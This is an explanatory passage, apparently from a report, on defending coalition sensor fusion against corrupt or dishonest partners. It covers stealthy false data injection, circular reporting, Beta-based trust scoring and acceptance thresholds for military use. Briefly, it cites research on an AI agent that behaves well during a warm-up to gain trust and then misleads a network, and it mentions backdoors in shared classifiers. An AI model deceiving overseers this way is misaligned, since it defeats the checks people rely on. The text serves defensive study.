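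This limit assumes that all the sensors are equally good and make independent errors, and that the receiver cannot tell which are corrupt. If the Americans know which half of the microphones are Kish's, they can still use the other half. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes a defence that can work even when most sensors are corrupt. If the receiver knows what statistics to expect from honest sensors, it can isolate the ones that deviate. The receiver needs a trusted source for those statistics, so this defence is close to using trusted reference data.

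### Recovering a position from a series of readings

A series of readings over time contains more information than a single one, because a ship's position now limits where it can be in ten seconds. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows when a receiver can recover a system's *state*, such as position and speed, while some sensors send arbitrary values. The receiver can correct for *q* bad sensors only if any two different starting states produce different readings on more than 2*q* sensors.

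Suppose only two sensors can distinguish between two possible positions. If one gives the reading expected for the first position and the other gives the reading expected for the second, the receiver cannot tell which reading is false. A third sensor that can also distinguish between the positions would show the receiver which one to reject.

The receiver can therefore correct for bad sensors only if they make up less than half the total. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems reach this maximum, which is three bad sensors when there are seven. Their result applies to systems whose numbers can be chosen freely, but a coalition's sensors have fixed positions and limited views. If only two of seven radars can see behind an island, the receiver has only two sensors tracking a ship there and cannot correct the error if either is bad.

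Noticing an attack takes fewer good sensors than correcting it. *Linear system security* (2017) gives an example with seven sensors in which an attacker must control five to go unnoticed but only three to prevent correction. If the attacker controls three or four, the receiver can tell that something is wrong but cannot recover the true state.

These results assume exact readings and a known linear rule for how the state changes, and Fawzi and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. A warship that can turn at will does not follow a known rule. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, allow for noisy readings by tracking with different subsets of sensors and searching for a reliable one. This method can limit the error but not remove it, and it requires an upper bound on the number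 of attacked sensors. Under further conditions, *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) recovers the exact state in some cases where the attacker controls more than half of the sensors.

### False data that fits the physics

Suppose three Kish radars on the coast each measure the bearing of a ship. On a map, the three bearing lines cross at the ship. If an intruder changes one bearing, the lines form a triangle, and the software can detect that something is wrong. If the intruder changes all three so that they cross two kilometres further north, there is no triangle, and the readings are the same as those the radars would have sent if the ship had been there.

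The size of the mismatch between the readings and the best estimate is the *residual*. For a linear system, a line of algebra shows why it can miss an attack. Let *z* be the readings, *θ* the estimated state and *Hθ* the readings that this state should produce. The residual is *z* − *Hθ*. If the attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, the estimate moves to *θ* + *c*, and the new residual is:

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*θ* + *c*) = *z* − *Hθ*

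The estimate is now wrong by *c*, but the residual has not changed. Much of the work on this problem concerns electricity grids, where operators use residuals to find faulty meters. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) explains that a residual measures only how far the readings are from the nearest physically possible set. The weakness therefore also affects nonlinear systems and machine-learning detectors that measure the same kind of distance.

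Checks over time are harder to evade. If the false ship appears suddenly or moves at 200 km/h, the software can reject it. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) proves that these checks catch attacks that single-moment checks miss, but some attacks remain undetectable. If an intruder starts with small changes and steers the false ship away from the real one at a believable speed, a real ship could have produced the same readings.

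If an American radar beyond the intruder's reach supplies a true bearing, the intruder can move the ship's reported position only along that line. A true bearing from a second American radar, taken from a different angle, fixes the position. Similarly, *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) shows that grid operators can rule out undetectable attacks on chosen parts of the grid by protecting the right set of meters. The Americans therefore do not need to duplicate every Kish sensor, but they must know which combinations of sensors would let an intruder move a track unnoticed.

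The receiver can also test a partner's data by moving one of its own ships without warning. If an American ship makes an unannounced turn and Kish's radar shows it sailing straight on, Kish's data is stale or invented. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) uses a related method to protect a drone's navigation. The drone makes small extra control movements, chosen so that false readings drift outside the range consistent with its secure sensors. In simulations, this exposed false satellite-navigation and laser readings.

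Pasqualetti and colleagues show that such tests add nothing against an attacker who knows the whole system and can alter enough of it. Such an attacker could, for instance, leave the data on the turn unchanged and falsify only the data on the other ships.

### Independent errors and circular reporting

Two sources have *independent errors* if knowing one source's error does not help the receiver predict the other's. Their reports will usually still agree, because both describe the same ship. Agreement is good evidence only if the two sources are unlikely to make the same mistake.

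If two tracks each have an error of 10 m, the error of their average depends on the correlation *ρ* between their errors:

10 × √((1 + *ρ*)/2) metres

| Correlation | True error of the average |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 7.1 m |
| 0.5 | 8.7 m |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10 m |

Ordinary fusion assumes a correlation of 0, so it always declares an error of 7.1 m. The worst case is *circular reporting*. The Americans send Britain a track, Britain passes it to Kish, and Kish sends it back under a new number. The returned track matches the American one exactly, so the consistency gate gives it a perfect score of 0. The fused track then has a declared error of 7.1 m without any new observation of the ship.

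*State Estimation* (2026) warns that the problem gets worse when two parties keep exchanging estimates. Suppose the US and Kish both start with the same track, with a 10 m error, and take turns sending each other their latest version. The declared error falls to 3.5 m after four exchanges and 0.8 m after ten, although the real error is still 10 m.

This overconfidence also makes the gate reject good reports. Suppose Britain sends a new, independent report 30 m away with a 10 m error. It would score 4.5 against the original American track and pass. But it scores 8.9 against a track with a stated error of 0.8 m, so the software holds the one report that could have corrected the mistake.

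### Covariance intersection

*Covariance intersection* is a way to fuse estimates without knowing how far their errors are correlated. (A *covariance* matrix describes the errors in several coordinates and how they are related.) If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two covariances, the fused covariance *P* satisfies:

*P*⁻¹ = *ωP*₁⁻¹ + (1 − *ω*)*P*₂⁻¹

The weight *ω* is between 0 and 1, and the software usually chooses it to make *P* small. Ordinary fusion adds the two inverses at full weight, but here the weights add up to 1, so the same information cannot count twice. With two 10 m tracks, the result is 10 m whatever the weight. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses a similar example to explain that the method correctly shows no gain when the correlation is unknown.

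Covariance intersection can still gain precision when the sensors have different strengths. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a radar often measures range better than sideways position, while a camera does the reverse. Suppose the radar's errors are 10 m in range and 100 m sideways, and the camera's are 100 m in range and 10 m sideways. Covariance intersection gives an error of about 14 m in both directions. Ordinary fusion would give 10 m if the errors were independent.

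The method protects against double counting but not against lies. Its guarantee requires *consistent* inputs, which *Resilient and consistent multirobot cooperative localization with covariance intersection* (2021) describes as estimates that do not understate their uncertainty. In the channel example, if Kish falsely declares an error of 1 m, the software minimizes variance by putting all the weight on Kish's position. The gate and the minimum error for each sensor type are therefore still needed.

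Covariance intersection also wastes information when errors are independent. If provenance records identified the original observations behind each report, the Americans could recognise their own track, drop it and fuse the rest normally. The method is a sensible fallback when partners withhold those records.

Sometimes the receiver knows which part of the error is shared. Suppose each partner's sensors have a separate 8 m error and a shared 6 m error because they all use the same faulty satellite-navigation correction. Each sensor's total error is 10 m. Iyer and colleagues fuse only the separate errors, then add the shared error once. For ten sensors, this gives an error of 6.5 m, whereas ordinary fusion would calculate 3.2 m. Adding more sensors of this kind cannot bring the error below 6 m, but adding one that finds its position differently might.

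### Partners that use the same classifier

Two partners can use different cameras and still make the same mistake if they run the same software. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, and a vehicle is equally likely to be a tank or a tractor. If the American system calls it a tank, the probability that it is a tank is 90%. If an equally accurate British system with independent errors also calls it a tank, the probability rises to almost 99%. If both systems run the same model and it makes the same mistakes on both cameras' pictures, the probability stays at 90%.

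The partners can run both systems on 1,000 trusted reference pictures and count how many both get wrong. If each system gets 100 wrong and the errors are independent, that count should be about ten. If it is 80, the second system adds little evidence. Even separately built systems tend to fail on the same blurred or distant vehicles, so a count somewhat above ten is normal.

Like other tests on clean pictures, this one would miss a backdoor that both systems had inherited from a jointly trained model. A report from a different type of sensor is better evidence. For example, a mark painted on a tank doesn't affect a microphone that picks up the engine, although an enemy could fool the microphone with a loudspeaker.

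### Objects that only one partner can see

If only Kish's camera covers a mountain valley, there is no second track to pass through the gate and corroborate a truck it reports there. If the Americans required two sources for every object, they could never accept the report.

Iyer and colleagues tested their tracker on pedestrians filmed by several cameras with heavily overlapping views. They discarded objects that only one camera had detected, because most of these were false detections. For car-mounted radars, they kept objects that only one sensor had detected. A two-source rule is reasonable where two sensors should have seen the object.

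A sensor's failure to detect an object is evidence that the object is absent only if the sensor could have detected it. Suppose Kish's report makes it 80% likely that there is a truck in the valley. An American radar that detects 90% of the trucks in its view and almost never gives a false alarm does not report one. The probability of a truck falls to about 29% if the radar covers the valley, but stays at 80% if a ridge blocks its view.

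The receiver therefore needs an accurate map of what each sensor can see, but a partner can falsify that too. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) notes that an attacker who can alter a source's detections can also alter its declared field of view. Kish could invent a truck and claim that its other cameras could not have seen it. The Americans can check some of that claim using a terrain map and the cameras' positions, if Kish will share them. The paper also warns that when several attackers report the same false object, it is hard to expose unless strongly trusted sensors report that nothing is there.

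A report can also imply something that others will be able to see later. If the only road out of the valley passes an American camera 20 km away, a truck driving at 40 km/h should reach it in half an hour. If it does, Kish's report was probably true. If it does not, that is weaker evidence against the report, because the truck may have stopped. Until then, the shared picture should mark the truck as reported by one source, so that nobody mistakes it for a confirmed track.

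### False warship positions in 2021

Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to avoid collisions. In June 2021, a public tracking site showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in Crimea. According to The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites*, the tracks came within two nautical miles of the base. Euronews (2021) reported that a live webcam showed both ships in port in Odessa, about 300 km away. The War Zone article also describes a later case in which tracking sites showed an American destroyer off Crimea although it had not left port.

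The analyst Bjorn Bergman found false signals for nearly a hundred ships, according to an interview carried by KENW (2021). Some AIS errors are easy to spot, such as those from faulty units that put ships in the Himalayas, which Bergman described to Euronews. The warship tracks were harder to spot because someone had apparently invented plausible routes. One showed an American warship passing through the Kerch Strait, which Russia controls. A check of speed and position might have passed this track, but the political context made it implausible. Bergman thought it extremely unlikely that the ship could have made the passage without a major confrontation.

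Another clue was that, according to Engadget, all the false positions came from shore-based receivers, while satellites showed the real ones. A false track that enters through one shore station can appear on many websites, and their agreement is no better than circular reporting. The satellites provided a separate route, but they would not have helped if someone had falsified the ship's own transmission, because both routes would then have carried the same false position. Nobody established who was responsible, although Engadget wrote that the data pointed to a common perpetrator, possibly Russia.

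If Kish had forwarded these tracks in good faith, Britain could have disproved the one for HMS Defender at once, because it knows where its own ships are. It might not have wanted to tell Kish the ship's real position, but it could have protected the shared picture by saying only that the track was false.

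## Trust estimated from a partner's record

When Kish reports a truck in a valley that only its camera covers, the Americans cannot check the report, but they can look at how often Kish was right in places where they could check. Repeated checks give a running estimate of Kish's reliability. The estimate serves the same purpose as the letter grade in the Admiralty System, but software can update it several times a second.

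### Counting consistent and inconsistent reports

The usual tool is the *Beta distribution*, a curve that shows how likely each reliability between 0 and 1 is. Two numbers fix its shape. The first, *α*, counts reports that were consistent with other evidence, and the second, *β*, counts inconsistent ones. A receiver that knows nothing about a partner can start both at 1, which makes every reliability equally likely. After *s* consistent and *f* inconsistent reports, the distribution is Beta(*s* + 1, *f* + 1), as *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) explains, and its mean is:

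(*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2)

Suppose eight ship positions from Kish agree with American radar. The distribution moves from Beta(1,1) to Beta(9,1), with a mean of 0.90. If the next two positions disagree, it becomes Beta(9,3), and the mean falls to 0.75. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed this kind of scoring for online commerce.

The counts also determine how uncertain the estimate is. Beta(9,1) and Beta(90,10) both have a mean of 0.90, but the standard deviation is 0.09 for the short record and 0.03 for the long one. These figures are valid only if each report is a separate test. A camera that sends ten pictures a second can produce eight consistent reports of one ship in less than a second, but together they provide little more evidence than one. The Americans should therefore count encounters rather than pictures.

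Many designs count bad reports more heavily than good ones, so that trust grows slowly and falls fast. If each inconsistent report counts triple, Kish's record becomes Beta(9,7), with a mean of 0.56. This mean is no longer an estimate of how often Kish is right. Under triple counting, the score of a partner that is right 90% of the time would approach 0.75 as its record grew. The receiver should therefore compare such scores only with others calculated in the same way.

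### How drones can score one another

Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy*, built a full system on these counts for surveillance drones that may belong to different owners and have no central server. Each drone watches the ground with a downward-facing camera, tracks what it sees, and sends nearby drones its position, camera settings and tracks, which takes much less bandwidth than sending video. Each drone estimates for itself how far to trust the others.

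It begins by predicting what a neighbour should have seen. The angle from the centre of a camera's view to its edge is:

arctan(*n*/2*f*)

Here *n* is the width of the picture and *f* the focal length, both in pixels. If *n* is 1,000 and *f* is 500, the angle is 45 degrees, so when a drone is 100 m up, its camera covers a strip 200 m wide. Objects outside the strip do not count for or against the drone.

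The drone then compares its neighbours' tracks with the fused picture. Each comparison gives a score between 0 and 1 and a confidence in that score. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, a paper on road traffic by the same researchers, sets out the rules. A sensor that reports an object adds evidence for it, and one that should have seen the object but did not adds evidence against it. The amount of evidence added equals the current trust in that sensor.

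Suppose drone A reports a truck, while B and C, whose cameras cover the same spot, report nothing. The truck's track starts at Beta(1,1).

| Drone | Trust in drone | Report | Truck's distribution | Trust in truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | Truck | Beta(1.9, 1) | 0.66 |
| B | 0.60 | Nothing | Beta(1.9, 1.6) | 0.54 |
| C | 0.90 | Nothing | Beta(1.9, 2.5) | 0.43 |

The software then updates its trust in the drones. A scores 0.43, which is the trust in the truck it reported, and C scores the remaining 0.57 because it did not report the truck. If both had records of Beta(9,1), trust in A falls from 0.90 to 0.86 and trust in C falls to 0.87. Both lose trust because the disagreement is not settled. If the same reports continue, trust in the truck falls further and A loses more trust than C. Agreement about other objects helps keep trust in an honest drone up.

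### Weighting fusion by trust

Hallyburton and Pajic fuse tracks with covariance intersection, the method for combining estimates whose errors may be related. They replace its usual weights with trust. If *τ*ᵢ is the mean trust in drone *i*, its weight is:

*w*ᵢ = *τ*ᵢ/Σ*τ*

Suppose an American drone with a trust of 0.9 puts a ship at 0 m along a channel, and a Kish drone with a trust of 0.3 puts it at 60 m. Their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If both declare an error of 10 m, the fused position is 15 m, instead of 30 m with equal weights.

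A low weight can't compensate for a partner overstating its precision, so the receiver still needs its consistency gate and minimum errors. If Kish declares an error of 1 m in this example, the fused position jumps to 58 m.

Software can also flag any track whose own trust falls below a threshold. The MATE design keeps flagged tracks in memory so that it can still use them to learn about the sensors that reported them. *GLST* (2026), a method for vehicles that share what they perceive, similarly reduces a doubtful partner's influence instead of cutting it off, to keep any useful observations.

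### What happened in the simulation

Hallyburton and Pajic tested the system in CARLA, a driving simulator that they adapted for drones. They placed 50 drones over a city on fixed routes, each taking ten images a second. For one case study, they picked 25 of the drones. After 1.5 seconds, an attacker made some of those 25 report objects that did not exist.

Precision, the share of reported objects that were real, dropped at once whether or not the drones used trust estimates. Those that did needed some evidence before they could tell which drones were sending false tracks. They then isolated those tracks and their senders, and precision returned to about its earlier level. Without trust estimates, it stayed low. The estimates were about 80% accurate on a scale where 100% means complete trust in every sound drone and no trust in the others.

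The researchers also varied the number of active drones from 10 to 50. Trust estimates became more accurate as drone density increased, both in peacetime and when attackers added false objects and removed real ones on up to half of the drones. In a separate test with false objects only, tracking got worse as the attacker took over more drones, but using the trust estimates improved tracking at every level tested.

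The results are promising for a coalition that flies many drones over the same area. They are weaker evidence about a careful enemy, because the simulated attacker scattered false objects at random and did not try to build trust first. The simulation also left out delays and lost messages.

### No overlap and the wrong starting trust

If a drone's view doesn't overlap with any other drone's, there is no evidence about its reliability. In one layout of ten drones, drone 3 shared parts of its view with four others, which provided a lot of evidence for estimating its trust. Drone 0 had no overlap, so its trust stayed at its starting value.

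A good record also shows less about areas where the partners' coverage doesn't overlap. Kish earns its score along the coast, where American radar can check its reports, but the Americans also apply that score to its reports from the valley, which nobody can check. An honest partner is probably about as reliable in both places if conditions are similar, but a dishonest one would keep its score high by telling the truth on the coast while lying in the valley.

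The starting counts matter most when evidence is scarce. Suppose the Americans start Britain at Beta(90,10) because of decades of cooperation, and Kish at Beta(1,1). If an intruder then makes each send ten false reports, Britain's score falls only to 0.82, while Kish's falls to 0.08. Hallyburton and Pajic warn that wrong starting trust can seriously weaken the detection of faults, especially where drones are sparse. Wrong starting trust can also harm honest partners, because if trusted British sensors report a ship that is not there, Kish loses trust for not reporting it.

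However, high starting trust can let a few well-protected sensors with strong records outweigh a larger number of doubtful ones, so the receiver no longer needs most of its sources to be sound. The receiver should give that trust only to sensors it has secured itself, not to everything an old ally sends.

Hallyburton and Pajic suggest giving newcomers a neutral start that limits their influence. The limit is loose because the weights use only the mean. A newcomer with a mean of 0.5 gets 36% of the weight next to a partner at 0.9, just as it would if the 0.5 came from a thousand checks. A more cautious receiver could use the value that the partner's reliability has a 95% chance of exceeding, which is 0.05 for a newcomer at Beta(1,1), 0.72 after eight consistent reports and 0.97 after 98.

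Starting new sources at a neutral score also gives a bad source a reason to come back under a new name. A militia unit with a score of 0.2 would rise to 0.5 if Kish registered it as a new unit. The receiver can prevent this only if its provenance records tie the new name to the old one.

### Discounting a single report

A receiver can discount a single report in the same way as a recommendation passed along a chain. In *evidence theory*, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, the receiver divides its belief into three parts: for a claim, against it and unknown. Suppose Kish is 90% sure that a vehicle is a tank. The receiver multiplies both sides of this opinion by a weight *w* and moves the rest to "unknown". Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *IPEK*, uses the same formula for reports that vehicles make about one another:

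- For: *w* × 0.9
- Against: *w* × 0.1
- Unknown: 1 − *w*

Low trust in Kish therefore leads to "we don't know" and not to "it isn't a tank".

*Subjective logic* divides trust in Kish in the same way. With *s* consistent and *f* inconsistent reports, the three parts are *s*, *f* and 2, each divided by *s* + *f* + 2. The method multiplies Kish's opinion by only the first part, belief in Kish, and treats everything else as unknown. The table compares the two methods, using Kish's mean trust as *w* in evidence theory and splitting the unknown part equally between "tank" and "not a tank" to get one probability.

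| Kish's record | Evidence theory: for, against, unknown | Probability of tank | Subjective logic: for, against, unknown | Probability of tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45, 0.05, 0.50 | 0.70 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 consistent, 2 not | 0.68, 0.08, 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 80 consistent, 20 not | 0.71, 0.08, 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.71, 0.08, 0.22 | 0.81 |

The methods give nearly the same result once a partner has a long record. They differ most for a partner with no record, whose report has no effect in subjective logic but moves the probability to 0.70 when the weight is a neutral mean. Subjective logic is safer for such a partner, although a receiver using evidence theory could get the same result by setting *w* to zero.

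Discounted reports can still conflict. Suppose one source reports "tank", another reports "not a tank", and each has a weight of 0.9. The classical rule for combining them (*Dempster's rule*) discards the conflict and leaves only 5% unknown. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as unknown, which leaves 82%. Both rules give a probability of one half that the object is a tank, but an officer who sees 82% unknown is more likely to ask for another look.

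### A partner that turns at the decisive moment

*Rational Trust Modeling* (2017) describes a "lag" attack, in which someone cooperates to gain high trust and then cheats. The Beta method is poorly suited to this because it assumes that a partner's chance of behaving well never changes (ElSalamouny and colleagues, 2009).

One remedy is to forget old evidence. There is an innocent reason to do this too, since a sensor that worked well last year may have degraded, as *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) points out. In one version of MATE, both counts drift back towards their starting values:

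*α*ₜ = (1 − *ω*)*α*ₜ₋₁ + *ωα*₀

Suppose Kish sends ten consistent reports a day for a year and then ten false ones a day, and each false report counts triple. The table shows Kish's score with and without forgetting, where *ω* is 0.1 a day.

| | After a year of good reports | After one day of lies | After three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Forgetting 10% a day | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

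Without forgetting, which gives older reports less weight, Kish could lie for about four months before its score fell below one half. Forgetting cuts this to three days, but Kish would still have a score of 0.99 when it first lied. Forgetting also erases the bad record of a partner that sends nothing for a few weeks, so the receiver should keep proof of a deliberate lie separately.

Testing partners only at the start can be worse than keeping no trust scores. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) studied networks of AI agents that scored one another during a warm-up period and then froze the scores. An attacker that gave correct answers during the warm-up did far more damage afterwards than it could in a network without trust scores. Updating the scores occasionally after the warm-up restored much of the protection. A coalition that grades Kish during a month of exercises and never revises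 the grade would have the same weakness.

Many studies also assume that an attacker attacks at every step, according to *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (2025), whose own model lets attackers choose when to attack. In a road traffic simulation, Abasıkeleş-Turgut tested dishonest vehicles that reported minor events correctly but hid serious ones, such as an accident near a school. The IPEK method scales rewards and penalties to how critical the event is. Two false reports about the most critical events lower a vehicle's score from 0.5 to below 0.1, and it takes five correct ones to recover. For trivial events, the same drop takes 29 false reports.

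When about a quarter of the vehicles were attackers that also gave false reports about one another's records, IPEK caught 90% of the attackers and wrongly excluded 8% of honest vehicles, compared with 77% and 21% for the Beta method. IPEK took an average of 251 seconds to exclude an attacker, compared with 207 for Beta. Both methods failed when colluding attackers made up more than about a third of the vehicles.

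Scaling penalties to the stakes is sensible for a coalition, but it could discourage honest warnings. If one mistaken report of a missile launcher lowers trust in Kish more than a hundred mistaken reports of fishing boats, Kish's officers may wait to report a launcher until they are certain.

No formula can detect a betrayal before it starts, because until then a loyal partner and a treacherous one have identical records. The Americans can make the record more informative by testing Kish on important matters as well as routine ones, for instance by moving their own warships unannounced and checking whether Kish reports them accurately. But a treacherous partner may still report accurately until the most important report.

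### Reliable on ships but not on people

A single score is especially misleading when most of the evidence is about one type of object. Suppose the Americans have checked 200 of Kish's reports of ships and found 190 correct, and ten of its reports of people and found six correct. The combined record gives a score of 0.93, but separate records give 0.95 for ships and 0.58 for people.

*Refined modeling of sensor reliability in the belief function framework* (Mercier, Quost and Denœux, 2006) extended discounting so that a source can have a different reliability in each context. To use this method, the Americans should sort Kish's record by what each object turned out to be, not by what Kish called it. Otherwise, mistaking a person for an animal would count only against Kish's record on animals.

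A separate record starts with little evidence. One compromise is to start it at the partner's general score but with a small count. If Kish's general score is 0.9, its record on people could start at Beta(1.8, 0.2). After six correct reports and four wrong ones, it would be Beta(7.8, 4.2), with a mean of 0.65, so the new evidence would outweigh the general reputation.

Liu, Wang and colleagues use this kind of start in SABER, a defence against vehicles that lie about a single object (*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, 2026). They are concerned that a vehicle can report a hundred cars correctly and hide the one that is about to cause a crash, and the hundred true reports will keep its score high. SABER therefore keeps a separate Beta record for each pairing of a vehicle with a suspicious object, and caps the vehicle's trust at the lowest score among its records.

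SABER adds up contradictions over time to decide which objects get a record. Let *p*₀ be the normal rate of contradictions and *p*₁ the rate it is meant to detect. Each contradiction adds log(*p*₁/*p*₀) to a running total, and each agreement adds log((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)), which is negative. The total never goes below zero. If *p*₀ is 0.1 and *p*₁ is 0.5, a contradiction adds 1.6 and an agreement subtracts 0.6. Three contradictions in a row would then pass a limit of 4, while later agreements would soon cancel out an occasional mistake.

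SABER then compares the vehicle's reports with evidence from the other vehicles only. This exclusion matters because under MATE, a vehicle's own reports of an invented object make that object look more real. The table shows results from simulated scenes with three to five vehicles, in which one vehicle sent false reports about one object for ten frames.

| Attack | Method | Liars caught | Honest vehicles flagged |
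|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a real object | MATE | 97% | 15% |
| Hiding a real object | SABER | 90% | 3% |
| Inventing an object | MATE | 11% | 10% |
| Inventing an object | SABER | 100% | 6% |

Harsher penalties did not fix the combined score. When Liu and colleagues made MATE's penalties four times as heavy, it caught 36% of the vehicles that invented an object but also flagged 32% of honest ones. SABER is much better against a persistent lie, but it can miss lies that last only one or two frames or move from object to object. It also can't settle a dispute between one liar and one equally trusted honest observer. This matters because a coalition of three countries will often have no more than two sensors on the same object.

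### The first to see a real target

Suppose a new Kish radar detects a real ship 40 km out. The American and British radars nominally cover that area but are too weak to see a ship of that size there. If all three radars have a trust of 0.9, the ship's track has a trust distribution of Beta(1.9, 2.8), which gives it a trust of 0.40, and Kish loses trust even though its report was correct. After a few such cases, its reports would carry less weight where they are most useful.

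In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in driving simulations that an adversary could exploit differences in viewpoint to make consistency checks blame an honest vehicle in up to 88% of scenarios.

Part of the problem is that the scoring treats an area as either visible or not. IPEK instead reduces a penalty when either observer is likely to be mistaken. If the two observers' chances of error are *p* and *q*, it multiplies the penalty by:

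(1 − 2*p*)(1 − 2*q*)

If the American radar is wrong 40% of the time at that distance and Kish's is wrong 10% of the time, the penalty shrinks to 16% of its full size. To calculate this reduction, the Americans need an accurate account of their own radar's weaknesses, which they can get by testing it on their own ships.

Later sightings can also correct the score. If the ship appears on American radar an hour later where Kish's track predicted, Kish should get credit for the early report and lose any penalty. Hallyburton and Pajic propose a step toward this as future work, comparing what a drone sees now with what others had predicted would enter its view. Such comparisons would also provide evidence about sensors whose views never overlap at the same moment, such as Kish's camera in the valley and the American one on the road out of it.

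## Accepting, discounting, holding or rejecting data

Suppose the Americans have looked at Kish's record, run their checks and concluded that its report of a truck in the mountain valley has a 10% chance of being false. This is a belief, and they must still decide whether to use the report. A 10% risk may be fine for counting traffic and far too high for an air strike. *Acceptance* is the decision to let data affect a model, a track or an action, and it depends on how serious a mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

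### The acceptance threshold

The receiver can make two kinds of mistake. Let *L*ₐ be the loss from accepting bad data, *L*ᵣ the loss from refusing good data, and *p* the probability that the data is bad. Accepting then costs *pL*ₐ on average, and refusing costs (1 − *p*)*L*ᵣ. The receiver should accept when the first amount is smaller, which happens when:

*p* < *L*ᵣ/(*L*ₐ + *L*ᵣ)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so neither has to be estimated separately. If accepting bad data is 20 times as harmful as refusing good data, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. If it is only twice as harmful, the threshold is 1/3, or 33%. The truck report, with a 10% chance of being bad, would be refused in the first case and accepted in the second.

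The receiver has to decide what "bad" means for each use. A ship's position that is 200 metres off is good enough for counting ships but useless for aiming at one. A batch of training images is bad if adding it would make the model worse, even if most of its labels are right.

The table applies the rule to three uses, with losses chosen for illustration.

| Use | Loss from accepting bad data | Loss from refusing good data | Accept if the chance of bad data is below |
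|---|---|---|---|
| Training batch that can wait | 20 | 1 | 4.8% |
| Warning of an approaching drone | 1 | 50 | 98% |
| Report that could support a strike | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

Refusing the training batch does little harm because the Americans can reverse the decision next month. A bad batch could put the same fault into every copy of the model, so the threshold for accepting one is strict. A partner whose batches turn out to be sound 95% of the time falls just short of it.

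A warning can be worth acting on even if it is probably false. If Kish reports an attack drone four minutes from an American base, the soldiers should take cover, because a false alarm would keep them in a shelter for half an hour, while ignoring a true one could kill them. But people react more slowly when false alarms are frequent, so accepting a false warning does more harm as false alarms become more common. A report that justifies taking cover may still be far too weak to justify firing a missile, since the object could be an airliner.

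Kish's record alone can hardly ever be enough for the strike, so the Americans need evidence from a source that Kish does not control. If they started with no knowledge of Kish, they would need about 1,000 checked reports without an error to bring the estimated chance of a false one down to 0.1%. Even that record would not protect them from a partner that had reported truthfully until now in order to lie about this strike.

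The losses are judgements that commanders and ministers should make before the operation, even if automated acceptance rules then apply the threshold. An officer who sets the losses during an attack can easily pick numbers that give the answer they want.

### Options between yes and no

Checking again is often the best choice. Suppose a further check always gives the right answer and causes a loss of *c*, including the loss from delay. Checking is the best option if *c* is smaller than both *pL*ₐ and (1 − *p*)*L*ᵣ. For the truck report, with *L*ₐ = 20 and *L*ᵣ = 1, the average loss is 2 from accepting and 0.9 from refusing. A check with a loss of 0.3 is better than either, and would be for any *p* between 1.5% and 70%. Real checks make mistakes, which narrows this range, but it would still cover many of the cases in which a receiver feels unsure.

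*Lower weight* suits quantities that software can blend. With less weight, a doubtful ship position can pull a track 15 metres instead of 30. It does not suit all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to carry out an air strike. It is also weak protection against a backdoor. Giving less weight to pictures of marked tanks labelled "tractor" reduces each picture's influence, but the model may still learn to associate the mark with that label if the collection contains no other marked tanks.

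*Quarantine* means keeping data in a separate store, where people and software can examine it but no model trains on it and no fused picture includes it. This suits training batches because later evidence may settle the doubt, such as British pictures of the same mountain road or the discovery of a break-in at Kish's archive. Each batch in quarantine needs a review date and a stated condition for release. Otherwise it can sit there for years, effectively rejected without anyone having made that decision or explained it to Kish. A sensor report can also go into quarantine, but only for seconds or minutes, as a tentative track that the display keeps separate from confirmed tracks.

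*Cueing* means using a report only to decide where to point one's own sensor. Suppose the Americans send a drone to the valley. It detects 90% of the trucks in its view, and when there is no truck it wrongly reports one 2% of the time. If the drone reports a truck, the chance that Kish's report was false drops from 10% to about 0.25%. If it reports none, the chance rises to 52%. A sighting therefore brings the chance well below the 4.8% threshold, but not below the 0.1% threshold for a strike.

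A false cue usually wastes only a flight, so the receiver can follow up reports it would never accept as fact. But an enemy can use false cues to draw the only drone away from another road. People who expect a truck are also more likely to see one in a blurred picture, so it is safer for an analyst who has not read Kish's report to identify the vehicle.

*Human review* helps if the reviewer has time and knows something that the software does not. Without independent information, the reviewer may delay a decision without improving it. If software flags 500 reports a day and each takes two minutes to review, one officer would need almost 17 hours. Reviewers should therefore focus on reports that are close to the threshold and could do serious harm. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* warns that compressed timelines can impair commanders'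 judgement, and that flooding their systems with noisy data can make their picture less clear.

### Undoing a bad decision

If the fusion system has kept the original reports, it can easily remove a false track by deleting Kish's reports and recalculating the picture from the rest. But nobody can reverse an action that someone has already taken because of the track, so the main concern is how far the data has already spread.

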